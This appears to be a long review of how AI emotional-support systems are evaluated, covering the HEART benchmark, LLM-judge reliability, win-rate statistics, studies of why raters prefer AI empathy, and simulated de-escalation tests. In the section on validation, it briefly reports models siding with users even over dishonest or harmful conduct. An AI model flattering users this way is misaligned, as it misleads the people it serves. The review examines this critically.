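*HEART* uses this method to rank people and AI models together. Of its 300 unfinished dialogues, 280 come directly from ESConv. The researchers chose points where the help-seeker had just revealed distress or asked for help, and excluded explicit plans for self-harm and cases that needed specialised clinical expertise. *HEART* therefore covers ordinary troubles such as grief, debt and overwork, and provides little evidence about crises.

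The other 20 are adversarial cases, in which a language model rewrote the help-seeker's messages to make them angry or resistant. In some, the help-seeker is hostile from the start. In others, the hostility builds gradually or flares up midway. All end with a hostile message that the supporter has to answer.

For each conversation history, three people from a pool of 12 crowdworkers and clinicians each wrote a reply, as did 16 AI models. Both groups had to write one to three sentences, which limits any advantage from length. Human raters then compared these replies and the original ESConv replies in pairs, without knowing who had written them.

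The paper describes a pool of 15 recruited raters, with five judging each pair, and says nothing about their profession or clinical training. Their preferences are therefore not evidence of what clinicians think. They had no rubric, while the LLM judges compared replies on five dimensions:

- human alignment: whether the reply sounds like a thoughtful person;
- empathic responsiveness: whether it acknowledges and validates feelings;
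- attunement: whether it picks up the details of this person's situation;
- resonance: whether it moves the conversation forward in a helpful way;
- task-following: whether it respects safety and the limits of the supporter's role.

Hippocratic AI makes one of the ranked models, Polaris 4.0, and took part in the research. *Do Language Models Offer Support the Way Humans Do?* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, lists two of its six authors at the company. Polaris came second, and the paper recommends it for voice conversations because it also answers quickly. The ranking may still be right, but the company's involvement is a good reason to want an independent replication.

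When raters compared a model's reply with a person's, they chose the model's in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and 17.4% were ties. The models' win rate is therefore 46.8 + 17.4/2 = 55.5% counting each tie as half a win, and 46.8 / (46.8 + 35.8) = 56.7% excluding ties. These figures are averages over strong and weak models, so a different selection of models would have produced a different result.

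The ties are puzzling because, according to the methods section, judges had to pick a winner. Based on HEART's agreement figures, though, the human raters seem to have had a third option. If they chose each side 41.3% of the time and a tie 17.4% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.413² + 0.413² + 0.174² = 37%. Their raw agreement of 79.5% would then give a kappa of 0.67, which is what the paper reports. If they had only two options and chose each equally often, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.59.

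The table shows half of the leaderboard's 18 entries. The last two columns are percentiles.

| Entry | Elo-style rating | Overall win rate | Empathic responsiveness | Task-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1611.8 | 85.9% | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Polaris 4.0 | 1604.0 | 80.1% | 78.7 | 71.3 |
| o3 | 1587.5 | 79.1% | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1561.8 | 69.6% | 68.3 | 65.8 |
| Best human | 1510.0 | 53.0% | 50.7 | 55.5 |
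| GPT-4o | 1495.9 | 48.5% | 41.1 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1471.0 | 45.2% | 50.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1384.6 | 13.8% | 18.1 | 15.5 |
| Original ESConv replies | 1343.1 | 11.2% | 10.3 | 17.1 |

GPT-5 leads overall, but Polaris leads on empathic responsiveness. If we average the five dimensions equally, Polaris comes first with 78.4 to GPT-5's 77.5. Which model is best therefore depends on how much weight each dimension gets. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from this ranking about the best current ones.

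"Best human" appears to mean the top-scoring of the three human replies to each history, although the methods section calls this the "average human". Picking the best of three after the judging raises the human rating, while each model had only one attempt. A typical person in the pool would probably have ranked lower.

GPT-5's lead over the best human is 101.8 points, which implies an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−101.8/400)), or about 64%. The ratings don't fit the column of overall win rates well. If GPT-5 met each of the other 17 entries equally often, its rating would imply an average win rate of about 66%, far below the 85.9% in the table. The two columns evidently measure different things, so one doesn't confirm the other. The overall win rate comes from the LLM judges, while the ratings weight each win by how decisive it was, from 1 to 5.

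### Where people and LLM judges part ways

Over 1,125 comparisons, HEART's LLM judges agreed with the human raters 78.7% of the time, almost as often as the humans agreed with one another (79.5%). Where the five human raters had no clear consensus and the LLM judges' verdicts were also mixed, agreement between the LLM judges and the humans fell to 61.3%, while chance agreement would be about 50%. These close calls matter most when ranking systems of similar quality.

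When the LLM judges disagreed with people, they more often favoured warm but generic replies, such as HEART's example beginning "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way." The LLM judges agreed with one another 85.9% of the time, more often than they agreed with people, so adding more of them might only strengthen this preference. A developer who used them to choose between versions of a chatbot could end up with one that comforts everyone in the same words.

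On the adversarial cases, people and LLM judges agreed 76% of the time. The leading models matched the human replies but did not beat them. People more often named the tension or set a limit, while the models tended to repeat reassurance. This is a plausible weakness in the models, but 20 cases are too few to establish it. With one independent comparison per case, a win rate of 50% would have an interval from 28% to 72%.

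### How uncertain a win rate is

For n independent wins and losses with a win rate of p, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. If a supporter wins with 15 of 25 independent personas, its win rate is 60% and the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25) = 0.098. The interval runs from about 41% to 79%, so the other supporter could well be the better one. Narrowing it to 5 points on either side would take about 370 personas.

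This formula is exact only when every score is a win or a loss. When each persona yields a fraction, as in ESC-Judge's stage scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends calculating the standard error from the spread of the scores. This usually gives a somewhat narrower interval, because a score of ½ is never as far from the average as a win or loss can be.

The calculation can be badly wrong if the tester treats related ratings as independent. Five people who rate the same two replies are all reacting to the same words. If one reply contains a clumsy joke, all five may vote against it, although the system might not make such a joke again in a hundred conversations. Repeated ratings by one person have a similar problem. Someone who dislikes being asked questions will vote against the more inquisitive supporter 20 times, but those votes all reflect one person's taste. In ESC-Judge, the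 nine verdicts on a pair of transcripts are related because they judge the same text, so 25 personas and nine skills don't make 225 independent results.

For groups of m related ratings, a common approximation is

effective number of ratings = total number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between ratings in the same group. Suppose five raters judge the same 20 pairs, and a supporter wins 52 of the 100 judgments, loses 33 and ties 15, for a win rate of 61.2% without ties. If we treat the 85 decided judgments as independent, the 95% interval is 51% to 72%, and the supporter seems to have won. But if the correlation between raters on the same pair is 0.5, the judgments are worth only a third of their number, and the interval widens to roughly 43% to 79%. This still leaves out the similarity between votes from the same rater.

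The correction can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that grouping questions about the same passage tripled the standard errors on one reading test. The software package *evalci* (2026) handles such data by resampling whole groups. For a test with simulated help-seekers, this would mean drawing 25 personas at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating the win rate from all the ratings for each persona drawn. Doing this thousands of times would show how much the win rate varies.

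HEART's formula for the uncertainty of its ratings does not account for such grouping. It sets the standard error of a system's strength to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons involving that system. This is too small by a factor of at least two even if wins and losses are fully independent, because the standard error of a log odds is never below 2/√n. The top of the leaderboard is therefore less certain than the formula implies. GPT-5 leads Polaris by 7.8 points, which implies an expected win rate of 51.1%. Distinguishing that from 50% would take about 7,600 independent comparisons between the two, and HEART has 300 dialogue histories.

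### When more data doesn't help

Adding conversations reduces the error from random variation between them, but it doesn't remove the judge's peculiarities. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on answers from two unnamed models. Three LLM judges scored the contests using five differently worded prompts. Messing used the average over all judges and prompts as the target, then calculated 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt. With 2,000 contests, those intervals contained the target only 78% of the time. They contained it more often with fewer contests, because adding data narrowed the intervals around one judge's opinion.

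Rankings also involve many comparisons at once. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains, testing every pair of K systems takes K(K − 1)/2 tests, so HEART's 18 entries make 153 pairs. If all 18 were equally good, about 8 pairs would show a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. *evalci* offers corrections that require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

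If a company privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, part of that score is luck. Messing estimates that choosing the highest scorer among 27 equally good versions would add about 41 Elo points with a single LLM judge and prompt, and about 7 points if the tester averages over several judges and prompts. For comparison, 24 points separate first place from third in HEART.

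A few votes can also decide first place. Messing cites *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), which found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena was enough to change the top-ranked model. The researchers chose the most influential votes to remove, so losing the same number at random would rarely matter. But the result shows how close the top models can be, even on a leaderboard with far more votes than any test of emotional support.

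### Opponents and cycles

A win rate depends on the opponents. Based on HEART's ratings, the best human replies would win about 37% of comparisons with the top three models and 68% with the bottom three entries. A company could therefore raise its model's average win rate by adding weak opponents. Elo ratings are harder to inflate this way because beating a weak opponent raises a rating only slightly.

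Many tests compare every system with one fixed opponent, which is cheap but can make the ranking depend on that opponent. Imagine three supporters and three equally common types of help-seeker. A perfectly consistent judge ranks the supporters as follows:

| Help-seeker | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | A | B | C |
| Grieving | B | C | A |
| Anxious | C | A | B |

A beats B with resistant and anxious help-seekers, B beats C with resistant and grieving ones, and C beats A with grieving and anxious ones. The three form a cycle, in which each wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and a third with the other. A looks best when B is the fixed opponent, C when A is, and B when C is. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and so predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, which is wrong in all three cases. A table of win rates for each pair and type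 of help-seeker would show both the cycle and which help-seekers produce each result.

LLM judges can also create cycles by being inconsistent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judge models compare answers to general instructions, such as requests for information or code. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three systems contradicted one another on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the systems were of similar quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave contradictory preferences on 21% to 23%.

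Averaging the results removed most of the inconsistencies. Xu and colleagues found no cycle among their 20 systems when GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders, but the ranking still depended on which system was the fixed opponent. Comparing every system with every other and combining the results with a Bradley–Terry model raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human-voted ranking from 0.950 to 0.964. The gain is small, and the study's prompts were not requests for emotional support. Cycles may be more common in emotional support because people want such different things from a supporter.

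### Margins and rare disasters

A plain win rate counts a slight advantage the same as a large one. Suppose A's reply is slightly better in six conversations and B's is far better in the other four. A's win rate is 60%. HEART's weighting would count each of A's wins as 1 and each of B's as 5, giving A 6 of 26 points, or 23%. The weighted figure is more informative if judges can reliably tell how large an advantage is, but it also gives the most influence to judges who often choose the ends of the scale.

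LLM judges may pick a winner even when two answers hardly differ in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored each answer in a pair separately on a ten-point scale, and the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. When the same models had to choose between the answers, they still picked winners, but often changed their choice when asked again. A large number of these verdicts can therefore seem like stronger evidence than they are.

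One quality can also improve while another gets worse. Beikzadeh and colleagues trained one version of a model only on preferences about empathy. When GPT-5 judged in the role of patients, this version won 93.6% of comparisons for empathy but only 47.8% for safety. A version trained for both won 77.6% for empathy and 62.6% for safety, so someone who saw only the empathy results would choose the first version.

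Most seriously, a win rate can hide rare dangerous replies. Suppose a supporter wins 90 of 100 comparisons, but in two of the ten it loses, the help-seeker says that they intend to kill themselves tonight and the supporter wishes them a good rest. Its win rate is 90%, the same as that of a supporter whose ten losing replies were only a little stiff. Over 100,000 similar conversations, we should expect the first supporter to fail this way about 2,000 times. A dangerous reply can also count as a win, because if both supporters miss the danger, the judge may prefer the more warmly worded reply.

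A supporter that makes no dangerous mistake in 100 independent conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, because a supporter with that rate would get through all 100 without a failure about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). To rule out rare failures, testers need many more conversations, and they need to choose situations where those failures are likely.

### Comparisons or scores?

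A tester could avoid many of these problems by scoring each conversation against a rubric and reporting the failures directly, but there is good evidence that scores have faults of their own. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used 403 pairs of replies in which one reply made appropriate use of what the system knew about the user and the other contained a deliberate error. When LLM judges scored the replies separately from 1 to 5, they scored the right reply higher in 63.0% of pairs and gave both the same score in 35.9%. When they saw the two replies together, they chose the right one 89.0% of the time. Counting each tie as half correct raises the result for separate scoring to 81%, which is still lower than for pairwise comparison.

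*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. It added irrelevant features to weaker answers, such as a more assertive tone or extra words, and LLM judges often preferred the altered answers in direct comparisons. The judges penalised the weaker answers more consistently when they scored each answer separately. The two results are compatible if a direct comparison makes any difference easier to notice, whether or not it matters, because the differences planted in *PersEvalBench* did matter. In emotional support, a sympathetic opening phrase could be a relevant difference or an irrelevant one.

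Neither study tested emotional support, but together they support reporting both scores and pairwise comparisons. Scores can show whether a supporter is good enough to use. Schmidgall and colleagues' psychiatric interviewer, for example, won most of its comparisons, but its scores were barely satisfactory. Comparisons can separate two good supporters that would get the same rating on a five-point scale. Neither an average score nor a win rate is the right summary for failures that could lead to a death, because many kind replies don't make up for one that leaves someone in danger.

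A developer choosing between two supporters might therefore look at the failures first. Suppose A wins 58% of comparisons with B over 400 independent personas, a clear lead, but clinicians find three dangerous replies in A's conversations and none in B's. These counts are too small to prove that A is more dangerous, but they are a reason to read those conversations and test both supporters on more cases like them before relying on the win rate.

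## Why raters often prefer AI replies for empathy

HEART's raters chose a model's reply over a person's more often than the reverse, and many other studies have found the same preference. The best known is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly selected 195 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors volunteer answers to medical questions. They put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and showed its answer beside the doctor's to three health professionals who didn't know which was which. The professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. By their average ratings, 45.1% of the chatbot's answers were empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

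The study tested single written replies to medical questions, such as whether a swallowed toothpick was dangerous. There were no follow-up messages, no patients rated the replies, and the professionals who did were also co-authors of the paper. One person had splashed bleach in an eye and feared going blind. The doctor's reply began "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for poison control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident and wrote three paragraphs of instructions and reassurance. The longer answer understandably scored higher for bedside manner, but the two replies differ in so many ways that the score can't be used to tell which difference mattered.

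### What later studies found

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) reused 65 of these exchanges with 1,454 lay participants. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5. The researchers also told them who had written the answer, sometimes falsely.

| Actual author | Told that a chatbot wrote it | Told that a physician wrote it |
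|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

The chatbot's text raised ratings by about one point, and the label "physician" raised them by about 0.3. The paper also gives overall averages of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for physicians, which don't fit these four figures, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is clear.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 15 studies from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy than the health professionals. Pooled across the 13 studies with usable data, the average AI reply scored 0.87 standard deviations above the average human reply. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time.

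Individual studies varied widely around that average, from −0.99 for a dermatology study that favoured the doctors to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints. The only study that used a validated empathy questionnaire found a difference of just 0.15. Howcroft and colleagues also warn that every rater was an observer. Some were patients, but they judged answers to other people's questions. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pooled difference of 1.02 from four studies, but it covers some of the same research, so it is not independent confirmation.

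*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments that came closer to emotional support, again with observers as raters. The 556 participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with a human reply and one from GPT-4. In every experiment, they rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate, even when the human writers were volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. But only five crisis-line volunteers wrote replies, so the result is much stronger evidence about how people in general would rate these replies than about how crisis workers in general compare with GPT-4.

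Cancer patients and oncologists judged empathy differently in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The study used 4,257 real written consultations with 17 Chinese oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same patients' messages. Three other oncologists and 20 cancer patients rated both sets of replies. The table shows how often each group rated a reply's empathy "great" or "excellent".

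| Type of question | Raters | Physicians' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explaining symptoms or test results | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Deciding on treatment | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Deciding on treatment | Patients | 70% | 17% |

The patients also found GPT-4's replies about treatment less complete and less trustworthy. Someone asking whether to have more chemotherapy may feel that a kind but vague answer shows little care. Still, the patients were rating other people's messages, and each rated more than 400 of them. In a study of thyroid questions that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, by contrast, patients favoured GPT-4 over surgeons at least as clearly as the surgeons on the panel did.

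### Length

The news site Quartz attributes the chatbot's lead in the 2023 study to the length of its answers, which averaged 211 words, compared with 52 for the doctors' replies. Ayers and colleagues checked this by looking at the doctors' longer replies separately. The professionals preferred the chatbot's answers to the longer half of the doctors' replies 71.4% of the time, and to the longest quarter 62.0% of the time (95% interval 54.0% to 69.3%). These figures imply that they preferred the chatbot's answers to the shorter half roughly 86% of the time.

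Length, or something that goes with it, clearly mattered. But the check can't show how much of the chatbot's lead would remain at equal length, because even the doctors' longer replies were short. Three quarters of the doctors' replies had no more than about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's had at least 168. Doctors who wrote more probably also thought harder about the person, so the comparison mixes the effects of length and effort.

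AI replies can score higher for empathy without being longer than human ones. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), people with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Their replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's, while those of two other models averaged 147 and 166. Raters gave the human replies 3.71 for empathy and the three models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. HEART, which limited both people and models to three sentences, also found that AI replies did better.

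*Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) also found that language models kept their lead over human writers after a statistical adjustment for word count. The study collected 3,652 replies to people who had received abusive messages online, such as "You're an idiot." Laypeople, licensed mental health professionals and four language models wrote the replies, and GPT-4o scored them. Such an adjustment is reliable only if some of the human replies are as long as the models', since otherwise the researchers have to guess how longer human replies would have scored.

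In a small study by Howcroft and colleagues, medical students rated ChatGPT's full answers about breast reconstruction as significantly more empathetic than those of surgeons and their staff, but its brief answers had no significant lead. Length therefore seems to explain part of the preference, and probably a large part in the 2023 study, but it doesn't explain why shorter AI replies beat longer human ones.

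### Structure and polish

Gueorguieva and colleagues think the models have learned a formula that people like. A typical reply restates what the person wrote, tells them their feelings make sense, and then alternates advice and information with more reassurance. The researchers labelled each reply for ten such tactics and looked for common sequences, or templates. The longest template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the first dataset and 40% of the human ones. In a second dataset, it matched 60% to 83% of replies from newer models and 6% of replies by Reddit users, who talked about their own experiences far more often.

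This shows that the models follow a pattern, but not that the pattern causes the higher ratings, because nobody rearranged the same content to see whether the scores changed. Ruben and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Eleven trained students coded 13 features of each answer without knowing who had written it. The chatbot's answers were more structured, more collaborative and more attentive to the details of the question. Among the chatbot's answers, a combined measure of structure and direct instructions did not predict higher empathy ratings once the researchers accounted for warmth and an unhurried tone. Among the physicians' answers, a measure that combined structure with encouragement to follow up did predict higher ratings.

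Replies that follow a formula have an advantage when raters judge single replies, but they may lose it in real use. A rater who reads one carefully ordered message sees only that it is thoughtful, while someone who brings a new worry to the same chatbot every evening may recognise the opening sentences within a few days.

### Validation without challenge

People may also rate a reply as warm because it agrees with them. In tests by the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues, reported by Quartz, 11 models sided with users 49% more often than people did, even when the user described something dishonest or harmful. A single agreeable answer left people more certain they were right and less willing to admit their part in a quarrel.

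A reply can validate a person's feeling without endorsing their judgment, but a rater who scores only warmth may give the same marks to a reply that does both. The studies above did not assess whether the person needed to hear something unwelcome, so their results don't show how much of the AI lead comes from agreement.

Agreement is unlikely to explain all of the preference for AI replies. In Bergner and colleagues' scenarios, someone has just been insulted or told that they deserve to die, so a supporter has little to challenge, yet the models still did better than people. They also did more than agree, offering 5.6 coping strategies per reply, compared with 1.3 from people. Whether so much advice counts as empathy depends on the definition. Bergner and colleagues treat encouragement to act as a sign of empathic listening, whereas *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic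 Communication* uses a six-part scheme that marks supporters down for unsolicited advice. Some of the strategies, such as confronting the harasser, could also make matters worse.

### Rushed or unselected writers

The doctors on r/AskDocs were answering strangers unpaid, in their spare time. On Ruben and colleagues' three-point scale of how hurried a reply seemed, the doctors' answers scored 2.42 and the chatbot's 1.11, the largest difference among the 13 features. Ruben and colleagues caution that these replies probably don't represent how physicians write to their own patients. More recent studies use the same weak comparison. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (2026), replies from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro again received better empathy ratings than physicians' replies on Reddit, which tells us little about physicians at their best.

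Other researchers compared AI with stronger human writers. Ovsyannikova and colleagues had ten people write replies, then used only the five whom a panel ranked as most compassionate. Raters still preferred GPT-4's replies, and the crisis-line volunteers did no better than these selected laypeople. However, the volunteers had trained for telephone calls, where they could use pauses and changes of voice that written replies lack. Quartz also describes a 2025 study of couple therapy in which 830 participants rated ChatGPT's written answers as warmer than those of 13 licensed therapists.

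In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared how well GPT-4 and trained people could suggest less distressing ways to see a bad situation. According to The Decoder, GPT-4's suggestions scored higher for effectiveness, empathy and novelty. When the researchers offered bonuses for better answers, people spent longer on them, but GPT-4's lead did not shrink. This is good evidence that haste doesn't fully explain the gap, at least for this skill.

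Caring about someone and showing it in text are different abilities. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* found no link between how empathic people said they were and how empathically they wrote. Brief coaching with feedback from a language model improved their messages. Raters can therefore prefer a chatbot's reply to one from a caring but untrained person because that person lacks a few habits they could learn quickly.

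AI's lead in empathy ratings is less reliable when professionals write for people in their care or prepare a careful explanation. Only two of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review had clinicians answer their own patients with access to their records. One favoured GPT-4 by 0.48 standard deviations, and the other, the dermatology study, favoured the doctors by 0.99. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (2026), 30 health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care. They gave an empathy score of 4 or more to 43% of the explanations written by physicians alone, 42% of those written by AI alone, and 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised.

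### Beliefs about who wrote the reply

People find a reply less empathic when they think a machine wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which more than 6,000 participants rated AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they believed a human had sent them. The effect held across message lengths, response delays and models, and came mainly from messages that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants also gave lower ratings when they suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI.

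This bias works against AI, so it can't explain why AI wins when raters know who wrote each reply. But it means that blind tests overstate the advantage a chatbot would have with users who know it is an AI. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' third experiment, GPT-4's compassion ratings were 0.83 points higher than the crisis-line volunteers' when raters didn't know who wrote the replies, and 0.38 points higher when they did. The share of accounts for which raters preferred GPT-4's reply fell from 74% to 62%.

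Correctly labelling replies as AI or human may completely remove AI's lead among the people who receive them. Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did. When the researchers labelled the replies correctly, recipients felt equally heard with both.

People can rate AI replies higher and still choose to hear from a person. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger and colleagues let participants decide whether a person or ChatGPT would respond to them. Participants chose a person 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox*, an article on psychologist Michael Inzlicht's website, yet rated the AI replies as more empathetic and better at making them feel heard. A blind win rate would not measure this preference for a person,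 because raters don't know who wrote each reply.

### The case that the advantage is real

The AI lead is too consistent to be an accident of one badly matched study. Health professionals, laypeople and some patients have all preferred AI replies. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review, rests on a meta-analysis in which, Gueorguieva and colleagues report, all 19 effects favoured AI, with a pooled difference of 0.54. The lead has persisted with longer human replies, cash bonuses, selected writers and, in several experiments, replies correctly labelled as AI or human. None of the explanations above accounts for all of these results on its own.

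The psychologist Mark Thornton suggests that the skill might be genuine because models draw on the collective intelligence of the many people whose writing they learned from, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. A model can learn which sentences people find comforting without feeling anything.

Expressed empathy is also useful in itself, because a frightened person who reads a clear, patient answer may sleep better, whoever wrote it. Bergner and colleagues had 431 people imagine receiving one of the abusive messages and then read a reply. Participants felt more heard and more able to cope after reading GPT-4o's replies than after reading those from laypeople or professionals. The advantage was much smaller than GPT-4o's own scores had suggested. For validation, the gap between models and professionals was 4.67 standard deviations when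 GPT-4o judged and 0.80, which is still large, when people did.

The evidence best supports the limited claim that current models are very good at writing a single message that most readers find caring, and better at it than most people without much practice. This claim doesn't extend to a whole conversation, where a supporter has to find out what is wrong and remember what the person said earlier.

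### Designs that separate the explanations

To test the effect of length properly, researchers need to give people and models the same word range before they write. Trimming the AI's answers afterwards could remove the advice and leave only the sympathy, or the reverse. HEART used a shared limit, and DistressBench adjusts its scores for length. A better test would repeat the comparison at several lengths, such as 50, 100 and 200 words, because doctors may do better with short replies and models with long ones.

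The human writers should be trained supporters who have enough time and are used to writing. Li, Herderich and colleagues came close to this with trained, paid participants, but they studied one technique rather than support in general. Researchers could also isolate the effect of polish by having a model tidy up the human replies without adding content. If raters then no longer preferred the AI replies, their earlier preference would have come from presentation.

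Conversations with several turns would test abilities that single replies can't show. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first dataset, the three models asked a question in only 1% to 11% of their replies. This is only a small disadvantage when the other person can't answer. Ruben and colleagues left out exchanges in which a reply asked for more information, because the question implied that the conversation had continued. This made their comparison cleaner, but a good supporter often has to ask such questions first.

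Raters should be people seeking help with their own problems. *Attitudes towards AI counseling* (2025) had participants discuss an issue of their choice in a live chat, then rate how far they felt heard, understood and respected. Some believed that their chatbot was a human counsellor, and they rated the session again after learning the truth. The difference between their two ratings measures how the AI label affects people who have a personal stake in the conversation. Testing whether a human would have done better would require some participants to talk to a trained person.

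Such a study also has to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference d between two groups at the usual 5% level, researchers need about

participants per group = 16 / d²

A trial needs only 21 people in each group to detect the meta-analysis's difference of 0.87, but it needs 400 if fair controls reduce the true difference to 0.2. In that case, a trial with 30 participants in each group would probably find no significant difference, but that result wouldn't show that trained people and chatbots are equally good.

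## Measuring de-escalation by how the simulated person changes

Evaluations measure de-escalation either by whether the supporter followed guidance or by whether the person became calmer. DistressBench does the former by scoring replies against clinicians' criteria.

De-escalation is meant to calm people down, so how much the person calms down is an appealing measure of it. But in a simulation, a language model plays that person, so the score also depends on what makes the model write calmer messages.

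### How a simulated person calms down

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, describe the mechanism in detail. Before the conversation, a language model writes a persona, the events that upset the person and a hidden intention, such as wanting to vent. It also writes rules for how this person will react to different kinds of reply. During the conversation, the simulator carries an emotion score from 0 to 100 and takes two steps after each reply:

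new emotion = f(persona and rules, conversation so far, previous emotion)

next message = g(persona and rules, conversation so far, new emotion)

Suppose a woman who only wants to be heard starts with an emotion score of 40. If the supporter suggests talking to her manager, her score might fall to 30 and her next message might be curt. If it asks what the meeting was like, her score might rise to 50 and she might say more. The supporter's result is her score at the end of the conversation.

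In other tests, a separate judge estimates the change. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) had GPT-5.4 fill in questionnaires on stress and mood on behalf of simulated people. The judge saw only their first two and last two turns, which made it less likely to mistake a supporter's warm wording for an improvement in the person. The paper still warns against treating these estimates as measurements of human states.

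*EMPA* (2026) uses a judge's ratings of the supporter's progress to update the simulated person's hidden state during the conversation. A generous early rating could make the person's next message warmer, which the judge might then take as further progress.

### Nonviolent communication

*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) tested whether a prompt could make supporters better at calming people. The prompt drew on nonviolent communication, a method of discussing conflict without blame. It told supporters to acknowledge feelings, avoid guessing at other people's motives and ask questions before giving advice.

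The simulated help-seekers were angry with someone else, such as a colleague or relative, and talked with the supporter for five turns. An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V3, then scored the change in the help-seeker from −2 (much more hostile) to +2 (much calmer or ready to solve the problem), where 0 meant no progress. The table shows average scores across 500 conversations, first with a standard prompt and then with the nonviolent-communication prompt.

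| Supporter | Help-seeker played by Qwen2.5 1.5B | Help-seeker played by Qwen3 4B | Help-seeker played by Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02 → 1.11 | 0.50 → 0.66 | −0.53 → −0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.05 → 1.23 | 0.20 → 0.39 | −0.69 → −0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.19 → 1.35 | 0.75 → 0.86 | −1.15 → −0.93 |

The prompt raised the score in all nine combinations, by 0.08 to 0.22 points. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found an improvement in all nine. With the most stubborn help-seeker, the prompt mainly led to stalemate instead of escalation. When Llama was the supporter, the share of conversations that escalated fell from 64.4% to 56.4%, while the share that de-escalated rose only from 24.4% to 26.6%.

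The choice of simulator affected scores much more than the prompt did. Replacing the easiest help-seeker with the hardest lowered scores by about 1.5 to 2.3 points. Sun and colleagues call the three help-seekers low, medium and high resistance, but they are three different models playing the part under the same instructions, which didn't specify how resistant to be. The researchers chose these models because they had noticed that help-seekers played by larger models stayed angry longer.

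The ranking of supporters also changed with the simulator. Mistral came first with the two easier help-seekers and last with the hardest. Llama came last with the easiest help-seeker and first with the hardest, which was a copy of Llama. A model may be good at calming an angry person simulated by the same model, although three supporters are too few to test this.

The scale also looks rather rough in the published example, in which a manager is angry about an employee's missed deadline. With the nonviolent-communication prompt, the conversation scored +2, even though the manager's last message says he is "still worried" and asks how to make the employee understand the consequences. With the standard prompt, he ends by asking what to do if the employee won't take responsibility. The paper scores that conversation −1 in one place but elsewhere calls it stagnant, which would be 0. The two endings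 seem more alike than a gap of two or three points would suggest.

### Forty turns with setbacks

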